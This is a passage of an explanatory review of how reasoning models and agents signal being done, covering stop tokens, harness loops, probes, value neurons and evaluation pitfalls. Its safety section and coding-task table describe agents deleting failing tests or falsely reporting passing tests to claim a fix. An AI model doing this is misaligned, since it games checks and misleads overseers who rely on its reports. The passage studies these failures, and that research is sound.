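# How language models represent being done, and what makes them stop reasoning

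## What it means for a language model to be done

A language model writes text one piece at a time until it stops. The stopping point hardly matters when a chatbot answers a quick question, but it matters much more for reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and an agent is one that runs commands, edits files or operates other software in a loop until a task is over. Nobody sets the stopping point in advance for either. Researchers have found that the numbers inside such models carry signals about whether an answer is right, whether a step worked and whether a task is finished. What those signals are, whether they make a model stop, and whether people can read or change them are mostly separate questions that rest on different kinds of evidence.

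### How a chain of thought ends

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce the next token, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

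A reasoning model's vocabulary includes a special token that opens the chain of thought and another, the end-of-thinking token, that closes it. Whatever comes next is the answer. At every step, the model gives the end-of-thinking token a probability, as it does every other token. That probability might be one in a million in the middle of a sum and 0.7 just after the model has checked a result (both numbers are invented). The model has no separate mechanism for ending its reasoning, so "the model decided to stop thinking" means that it generated the end-of-thinking token.

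Training can put little pressure on when a model stops reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither part rewarded stopping at a good moment. Responses grew steadily longer during training, while accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Newer models get some pressure: DeepSeek trained the effort modes of its V4 models with different length penalties. Where a model stops therefore depends partly on a product setting as well as on the problem. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lengthens an answer on AIME 2026 from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

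Even an end-of-thinking token doesn't guarantee that a model has finished reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted one partway through the reasoning of four models. In two of them, an answer nearly always followed. The other two produced a second end-of-thinking token in 16% to 34% of runs on average, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose where to insert the first. The text before the second token looked like more reasoning, including "Wait". Where the researchers made the comparison, runs in which the model produced the first token itself never contained a second.

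### How an agent ends a task

An agent needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes the usual loop. The model replies, and if the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, feeds back the result and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the text of that reply becomes the final report. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same kind of loop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots and presents it as a short program, where the line that checks for a missing tool call has the comment "done".

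In other harnesses, the model ends a run with an explicit action. In *HexaShell* (2026), which covers robots controlled through code, the model can call a finish tool and must give a status, such as "stuck", when it does. Limits on turns, time or money can also end a run before the model does.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) counts how 1,080 agent runs ended. The agent submitted its work in 823 of them, and 165 ended because a reply contained only text. The remaining 92 ran into limits, parsing errors, cut-off output or a detector for agents stuck in loops. In 67 of the 165 text-only endings, the final reply was really a tool call in a format the harness didn't expect, so the harness ended the run while the model was still trying to continue.

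### Four meanings of "done"

"Done" can mean at least four things here:

- The answer is right, or the task is finished in fact. This depends on the world, and checking it takes something outside the model.
- The model has settled on an answer. If someone cut the reasoning short and forced an answer now, it would match the one the model would eventually give.
- The model decides to stop. It produces the end-of-thinking token, calls a finish action or sends a reply with no tool call.
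- The model says that it is done. Such a statement is a completion claim.

Some software already distinguishes two of these. GitHub's *The agent loop*, documentation for a coding agent, lists one event for "the loop has ended", which always fires, and another for "the model considers the task fulfilled", which fires only if the model signals it. In autonomous mode, if the loop ends without the second signal, the harness sends the model a message telling it to keep working.

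Models can also complete a task without correctly reporting that it is done. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on household tasks in a simulator, with no feedback on whether an action had worked. They scored the state of the simulated house separately from the agent's closing report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct closing report was also required, their success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. In the paper's example, an agent turns on the lamp it was asked to turn on and then keeps moving around because it has not recognised that the task is over.

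The table below illustrates the combinations with a coding task. The first row is an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which an agent handles the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the code, edits it, reruns the tests, sees them pass and reports the fix. The other rows are variations on this run.

| What happens | Fixed in fact | Settled | Decides to stop | Says it is done |
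|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit works, the tests pass, the agent reports it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The edit works, but the agent keeps rerunning tests that already pass | yes | yes | no | no |
| The agent reads the code and quits with the status "stuck", one line short of a fix | no | no | yes | no |
| A limit of two turns cuts the run off before the edit | no | no | no | no |
| The agent edits the wrong function, skips the rerun and reports that all tests pass | no | yes | yes | yes |
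| The agent deletes the failing checks from the test file, the tests pass, and it reports a fix | no | yes | yes | yes |

The second row is the agent's version of overthinking, which means continuing to reason after the earliest point at which the model, if forced to answer, would be right and would stay right. The last two rows have the same pattern of answers but are different failures. In the last row, the test run supports the claim because the agent has broken the test. A passing test is evidence that the task is actually finished, but it can be misleading.

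### Why the difference matters for safety

These mismatches cause four safety problems. Premature termination is stopping before reaching the answer or finishing the task. In a false completion claim, the agent reports work it did not do. Reward hacking on verification means passing a check without doing what the check was meant to test. Unjustified confidence is settling on something and acting on it with more certainty than the evidence supports, as when the agent in the fifth row installs its untested edit on a live service. All four get worse as people delegate longer tasks, since the person in charge is likely to read the last message and skip the forty turns before it.

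Harness designers can close some of the gaps by restricting when an agent can submit. When a test runner is available, the coding agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) cannot submit until it has run the tests on its latest edits. This prevents the skipped rerun in the fifth row but not the deleted checks in the sixth.

Wang and colleagues put some arithmetic behind the value of a reliable verdict. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that a checker judges each attempt correctly with probability α, and that the agent retries whenever the checker reports a failure, up to k attempts. The chance that a step truly succeeds and passes the check is then

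p* = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α is the chance of a retry.

If a task has twenty steps and each attempt at a step is correct with probability p = 0.85, a model with no checker completes the whole task about 4% of the time. With up to five attempts per step and a checker that is right 90% of the time, this rises to about 67%. With a checker that guesses at random, it is about 2%, lower than with no checker. The formula assumes that retries are independent, so a model that repeats the same mistake will do worse.

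### Reading and changing what is inside

As a model processes a token, it passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which changes the list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. In the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, each hidden state has 7,168 numbers and there are 61 layers, so a single token produces about 437,000 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. For example, if a hidden state were (2, −1, 0.5), a linear probe with weights (1, 1, 2) and an offset of −1 would compute 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and convert that into a probability of 0.73. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and had another model mark the intermediate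 answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

Two measures of a probe's quality are AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Calibration is how closely probabilities match observed frequencies. If 60 out of 100 answers scored at 0.8 turn out to be right, the probe is off by 0.2 there, and the expected calibration error averages such gaps over the whole range of scores. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every score of a well-calibrated probe makes its probabilities too low but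 leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

Probes only read the hidden states, while steering changes them by adding a direction as the model runs. Adding three times (0, 1, 0) to the toy state gives (2, 2, 0.5), and the model computes the rest of its output from there. The test of steering is whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance whether the end-of-thinking token becomes more likely. The toy probe would now read 0.98, but this isn't evidence about the model because it follows from the arithmetic alone.

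Activation patching copies hidden states, the model's internal numbers, from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second with some of those states pasted in and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If pasting at one layer raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 70% (invented figures), the pasted states were enough to change the answer.

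To study stopping, a researcher would copy states from a run that is about to close its chain of thought into a run that is still in the middle. This tests whether the copied states are sufficient to cause stopping, while copying in the other direction tests whether the states being replaced are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If a model holds its stop signal in two places and either is enough to make it stop, overwriting one changes nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that it plays no role.

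### What a probe result leaves open

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to the method itself, because the probe is a separate classifier with no connection back to the model's own computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding that a network contains some piece of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can pick up accidental correlations because hidden states have so many dimensions. It recommends treating a probe result as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening.

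In the test-fixing example, the agent has just read the output of the rerun, so its hidden states very probably encode whether the tests passed, and a probe could easily find this. But the agent might have written the same closing message whatever the output was, because reports of success usually follow an edit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models they probed encode correctness but fail to use it when deciding how long to reason.

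### Earlier work

Research on how networks represent being done, and on what makes them stop, predates reasoning models. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) gave networks a dedicated halting unit and penalised them for each extra step of computation. In one variant, the networks learned halting values that kept the penalty low while they still did their work in the later steps. Some small specialised models still use dedicated halting units. For example, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) trains the unit to predict whether the current state would already give a correct answer.

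*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the early landmark on self-knowledge, found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were true. They could also learn to predict which questions they would get right, although these predictions were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task. According to a footnote, in making these predictions a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

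## Reading from hidden states whether an answer is right

A chain of thought often contains several attempts at the same problem. The model reaches an answer, writes "wait", tries another approach and reaches a second answer, which may differ from the first. Researchers can therefore study whether intermediate answers are correct. If the hidden states at right attempts differ systematically from those at wrong ones, a probe can learn to distinguish them.

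### Probing each attempt

Zhang and colleagues tested this in April 2025 on six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), which is small by current standards. Five of the six are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing models to imitate the reasoning of its much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the results are early evidence about a narrow group of models. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME, and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). The researchers split the chains of thought at expressions such as "wait", then merged any piece without an answer into the nearest piece with one. Each chunk then had one answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled y = 1 for right or y = 0 for wrong. The probe predicted y from e, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk.

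The probe is a small network with two layers:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The first layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in e, and ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero. The second layer combines the results into one number, which σ converts to a probability. When the researchers searched for the best settings, many probes did as well without the first layer, so for those probes a single weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

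Most answers in the data are right, so a lazy probe could score well by calling everything right. To prevent this, the training loss gives right answers less weight:

L = −(1/N) Σ [wα · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here w is the ratio of wrong to right chunks, and α is a setting the researchers tuned. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, about 77% of chunks were right, so w is about 0.3. With α = 1, three right chunks would weigh roughly as much as one wrong one, and an ideal probe would score a chunk with a 77% chance of being right at 0.5, making the scores miscalibrated. Tuning α can correct this.

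Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as AUROC above 0.7 and calibration error below 0.1 when the training and test problems came from the same collection. In their detailed figures, however, the Llama 8B probe reached an AUROC of only 0.67 on KnowLogic, and calibration error was 0.10 or more in 6 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best AUROC, over 0.9, on AIME. That figure is based on 104 chunks from 25 problems, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the researchers discarded every run longer than 30,000 tokens.

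The probes did less well on unfamiliar material. The table gives the AUROC for the Llama 8B model, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

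Probes trained on mathematics were not much better than guessing on logic puzzles. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were badly off. The AIME column has the worst calibration throughout, probably because only about 35% of this model's AIME chunks were right, and probes trained on easier problems predict a higher success rate. Anyone using a fixed threshold, such as 0.85, would have to recalibrate the probe for each new kind of problem.

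Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes only a short solution. This probe did much worse on MATH than the one for the distilled model, and they suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the chat model produced only one example per problem. Its probe had at most 1,000 examples to learn from, compared with 6,259 chunks for the distilled model.

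Their last experiment tested whether the model acts on the signal. They took finished chains of thought from the Llama 8B model on MATH, used the probe to score the attempts in order, and cut each chain at the first attempt whose score passed a threshold, taking that attempt's answer as final. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% with no cut, and the chains were about 24% shorter. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy didn't change and the chains were 19% shorter. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts gave about 82.5% accuracy, against 87.4% for the probe at a similar length.

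So the model often kept writing after its hidden states indicated that its answer was right. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to use the information, which is fair if the aim is to save tokens. It is less clearly a failure in terms of the training reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, had no term for brevity, and under a reward like that an extra check carries no penalty and occasionally catches a mistake.

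### Predicting success before there is an answer

The signal appears before the model has finished an attempt. Zhang and colleagues labelled every paragraph in a chunk by whether the answer it led to was right, then trained a new probe on those paragraphs, again for the Llama 8B model on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk and 10 points lower halfway through. Accuracy is a poor measure here because calling every answer right would score about 77%, but the AUROC also rose towards the answer.

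Linear probes can predict whether an answer will be right from the first four tokens of a chain of thought. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, using 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. David averaged the hidden states of the last four tokens before a cut-off point in each chain of thought, compressed each average to at most 128 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. With the cut-off at four tokens, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.84. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe must be relying mostly on the model's representation of the question.

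Part of that 0.84 comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a classifier given only each problem's group would already reach an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Both are well above chance, but problems within a group also differ in difficulty, so the probe could still be relying on that. Testing whether such probes detect anything about the particular attempt requires separate experiments.

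David also limited every response to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 chains of thought reached that limit. Some of the "wrong" labels therefore probably mean that the model was cut off before it answered, and the probe may partly be predicting length. However, a simple alternative that combined the number of tokens so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token did badly, with an AUROC of at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

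The probe appeared to get worse later in the chain of thought, the opposite of what we would expect if the signal grew as the model worked. David attributes this to selection. Easy problems finish early, so the problems that remain at 256 tokens are mostly hard ones with wrong answers, and among hard problems, wrong answers are harder to tell from right ones. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. The same selection effect can distort any study that compares early and late points in a chain of thought without following the same problems.

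Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, probed the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's answer would be right before it had written anything. They had two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, reason step by step through three sets of math problems. They balanced the data so that half the answers were right and guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text of the question alone. The table shows accuracy before the first token.

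| Model | Problems | Probe on hidden states | BERT on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe on hidden states outperforms BERT in all six rows, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. But BERT, which has no access to the model, achieves most of the probe's performance in five of them. Much of what the probe predicts can therefore be predicted from the wording of the question.

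Giving the probe more of the solution helped less than one might expect. On Llama's olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. The largest rise was for Mistral on AQuA, from 64.7% to 80.2%, but BERT also improved there, from 60.1% to 71.8%. When Afzal and colleagues read the failed solutions, they found that Mistral often wrote that the answer options must contain a mistake, which a reader could notice from the text without any hidden states.

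Another experiment by Afzal and colleagues separates predicting success from having the answer ready. They stopped Llama partway through 100 solutions per collection and told it to give the answer at once if it already knew it. Halfway through the olympiad problems, the forced answer matched the eventual one in only 28 of 100 cases, and even with 99% of the solution written, it matched in only 57. The probe predicted success best on this collection, yet the model mostly could not yet produce the answer. Some of these mismatches surely come from the blunt instruction, which Llama was not trained to follow, but a high probe score early in a run does not show that the work is done.

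### Decoding the answer before the model writes it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which option a model would finally choose on multiple-choice questions, whether or not it was correct. Of the four meanings of "done", this concerns whether the model has settled on an answer. The models they studied, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), were much larger than those in the earlier probe studies. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

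They compared three ways of finding the answer from the first part of a chain of thought:

- An attention probe reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far. It learns to give each token a weight, averages the hidden states with those weights and turns the average into probabilities for options A to D.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose an option immediately.
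- A text monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the written reasoning and names the option the model has committed to, or answers "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

The weighted average was essential. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers ran much of the study, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best attention probe was right 87.98% of the time on MMLU, averaged over every position in the chain of thought. Linear probes that read a single token never exceeded 31.85%, where guessing gives 25%. Zhang and colleagues could use a single token because they chose one at the end of an attempt. At an arbitrary position, the current token may contain no information about the answer even though earlier tokens do.

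On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering both recovered the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the chain of thought, while the text monitor needed to read much more of it. In one example about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option as soon as the question ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Goodfire adds that the word describes a mismatch between the text and the internal state and is not an accusation of deception.

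On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the text and the hidden states reveal the answer at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker in GPT-OSS.

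The early decoding is not very surprising, because if a model knows a fact, its hidden states ought to contain it by the end of the question. A person who also knew the fact could predict the model's choice without reading any reasoning, and the researchers let the monitor answer "N/A" so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. The gap measures how long the text continues without revealing a choice that the model could already have made. The results by model size fit this explanation. On MMLU, the probe's accuracy for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, presumably because such a small model has memorised fewer of the answers.

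A long chain of thought can still change the model's answer to an easy question. In another MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 initially leaned towards an option that was correct for Python 2, an older version of the language. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different option at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern more widely by having the monitor label turns, meaning steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those runs contained 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. They write in the abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's reading, but a ratio of about two to one is too small to support that wording. The timing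 also varied between datasets and models. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times. It showed no such increase on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turn tended to come before the jump.

The same probes can end the reasoning early. When the probe's confidence in one option passes a threshold, the software stops the model and takes the probe's option as the answer. Goodfire reports these results, with a threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1:

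| Questions | Model | Accuracy as a share of the full-length result | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| MMLU | GPT-OSS | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS | 98.2% | 26.1% |

The 100.8% is a difference of about one question. Lowering the threshold to 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved half of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU in their abstract, but the 68% at the stated threshold is the safer figure to quote. The probe was trained only on MMLU, yet its confidence stayed well calibrated on GPQA-Diamond. This is better transfer than Zhang and colleagues saw between logic and mathematics. But both datasets use four-option questions, and a probe that chooses among A, B, C and D can't supply the answer to an open question or a coding task.

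### Value: the chance of success from here

Probes that predict an eventual result from a partial run are estimating something that already has a name in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system learns from rewards. Suppose a model earns a reward r of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The state s is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The value of that state is the reward to expect if the model carries on from there:

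V(s) = E[r | s]

A half-written solution has a value of 0.7 if 70 out of 100 continuations would end in the right answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) argue in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that a very small part of each hidden state carries this value.

Their probe is again a two-layer network, but they trained it with temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating value. In place of matching every state to the final result, the method compares each prediction with the next one:

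δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) before the last state, and δ_T = r − V(s_T) at the end

The loss is the sum of the squared errors δ². The discount factor γ is close enough to 1 to ignore here. If the probe outputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in three successive states and the answer turns out to be right, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the last error involves the real outcome. Reducing the others brings neighbouring predictions closer together, so what the probe learns about final states also affects its predictions for earlier ones.

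### Why token probabilities might contain value

Xu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look for value inside a model that only outputs token probabilities. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model gives to token a in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of choosing that token. Suppose that training has found the best possible π for an objective that adds a bonus for keeping the choices varied:

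Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The second term is the bonus, and the temperature β sets its size. The π that maximises this expression gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). To make the probabilities add up to 1, one divides by their total, and it is convenient to write that total as exp(V(s)/β), where

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Taking logarithms gives the relationship that motivates the paper:

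log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β

For text, it becomes simpler. Choosing a token just appends it, so the next state is certain, and it can be written s + a. If the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, choosing the token is worth exactly as much as being in the state it leads to. So Q(s, a) = V(s + a) for every token except the last, and

log π(a|s) = (V(s + a) − V(s))/β

Token probabilities therefore depend on the difference in value between one state and the next. They don't depend on how high the value is. Take β = 0.1, a state with value 0.90 and two possible next tokens that lead to states worth 0.878 and 0.739. The formula gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Now subtract 0.6 from all three values. The model is in far worse shape, at 0.30 instead of 0.90, and the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2. Adding up the formula over a whole response shows the same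 thing:

Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = (r − V(s₀))/β

The values of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the difference between the reward and the starting value. Adding the same amount to both does not change any token probability.

This is a problem for the argument, because the probe has to read the level. When Xu and colleagues ask whether a model will solve a problem, they compare values across different questions at s₀, before the first token. A model could produce the right token probabilities for each question without representing anywhere that it is much more likely to solve some questions than others.

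The V in the formula includes the bonus for varied choices, so it is not quite the chance of success either. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so V can never rise from one token to the next. The chance of success does rise, for example when the model finds the key step of a proof. A common variant of the objective penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The left-hand side then becomes log(π/π_ref), the model's log-probability minus the reference model's, so V can rise as well as fall. But finding the difference in V then requires comparing the two models' probabilities.

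Real training also only approximates the ideal policy, and the algebra doesn't specify where in a network a quantity is located or how many numbers encode it. Xu and colleagues present the relationship as a motivation for the search, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

A "neuron" in this work is one of the numbers in a hidden state. To find which ones the probe depends on, Xu and colleagues added up the sizes of the probe's weights on each number and dropped the numbers with the smallest totals, leaving the rest of the probe as it was. The probe's AUROC for predicting success from the question alone hardly changed, even with 99% of the numbers dropped. They call the remaining 1% value neurons. The pattern held in models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Gemma families.

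The value neurons are also fairly stable. In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than 60% of the value neurons found with either GSM8K or ARC, a collection of science questions, were found with both. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create them from nothing, since a base Qwen model and two versions with further reinforcement learning shared about 28% to 29% of their combined value neurons, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

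Before a model started writing, its value neurons predicted whether its answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two collections. Question length alone gave 0.62, and it beat the value neurons on both collections for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons, because it uses their best pruning level in each case. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.52, barely better than chance. At the end of a finished response, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

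The other group is named after dopamine neurons in the brain, which become more active when a reward is larger than expected and less active when it is smaller. Their counterparts in a language model would track δ, the change in value from one step to the next, and so register whether a step has just helped or hurt. The researchers' main example is neuron 1,517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a problem that the model looked likely to fail but eventually solved, the neuron's activation spiked at around the 200th token, where the model derived a key result. On a problem that started well but ended badly, the activation fell between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model made its mistake.

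Those cases are hand-picked, and the overall relationship is looser. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict these jumps in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rank correlation between predicted and estimated jumps averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the probe helped models on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Three models wrote four candidate versions of each next paragraph, and the researchers kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when the model judged its own candidates.

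The largest effect comes from an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a network to measure how performance changes. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. Accuracy fell to 37.0% for layer 2, 13.6% for layer 3, 29.4% for layer 4 and 1.2% for layer 5. Zeroing a random 1% left it between 73.4% and 77.0%. A later version of the paper compared the value neurons in layer 2 with other parts of the network that earlier research had identified as unusual, such as those with extremely large activations. Ablating any of these left accuracy at 65.8% or higher.

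So the model needs these numbers to solve mathematics problems, but perhaps not because they carry value. They could also carry other information, and damage in an early layer affects every layer after it. Xu and colleagues list possible confounds that include the stability of the probe across runs and large activation magnitudes, since setting a very large number to zero pushes the model far from any state it normally visits. They describe the interventions as preliminary and thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

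A sharper test would shift the numbers rather than remove them, so that the probe's estimated chance of success drops from high to low. If the model uses value, it should behave as though the attempt were going badly, perhaps by checking its work or trying another route. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of targeted steering as a natural next step.

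## Whether probes read this attempt or only the difficulty of the question

Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.9 to a chain of thought that ends in a right answer and 0.2 to one that ends in a wrong answer. The probe may have detected how well each attempt was going, or only that the first question was easy and the second was hard. Most probe studies pool attempts at many different questions, and a score computed over the whole pool can't distinguish between these explanations.

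Hidden states contain enough information to predict a question's difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) measured difficulty by the number of tokens a Qwen model spends on a problem. Probes on four models predicted that number with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79.

A probe that reads only a question's difficulty can help decide how much computation to give the question, but not which of several runs on it to stop or which of their claims of success to believe.

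### Two tasks and a hundred pairs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two coding tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate as a risk score, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

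The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs for the AUROC. A pair counts as one if the failed run has the higher risk score and as half if the scores tie.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Risk scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 against 0.1 | 81 |
| easy task | hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 against 0.9 | 0 |
| hard task | hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
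| easy task | easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |

The credit adds up to 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.900. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500. The predictor gets its high overall score only from the difference in difficulty between the tasks, and it can't distinguish failing runs from successful ones on the same task.

Pooled AUROC is always a weighted average of these two kinds of comparison:

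A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. w shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks, because the number of cross-task pairs rises with the square of the number of tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a w of about 0.0007 for one model's ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. If a monitor's ranking within every task went from random to perfect and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

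### Repeated attempts by the same agent

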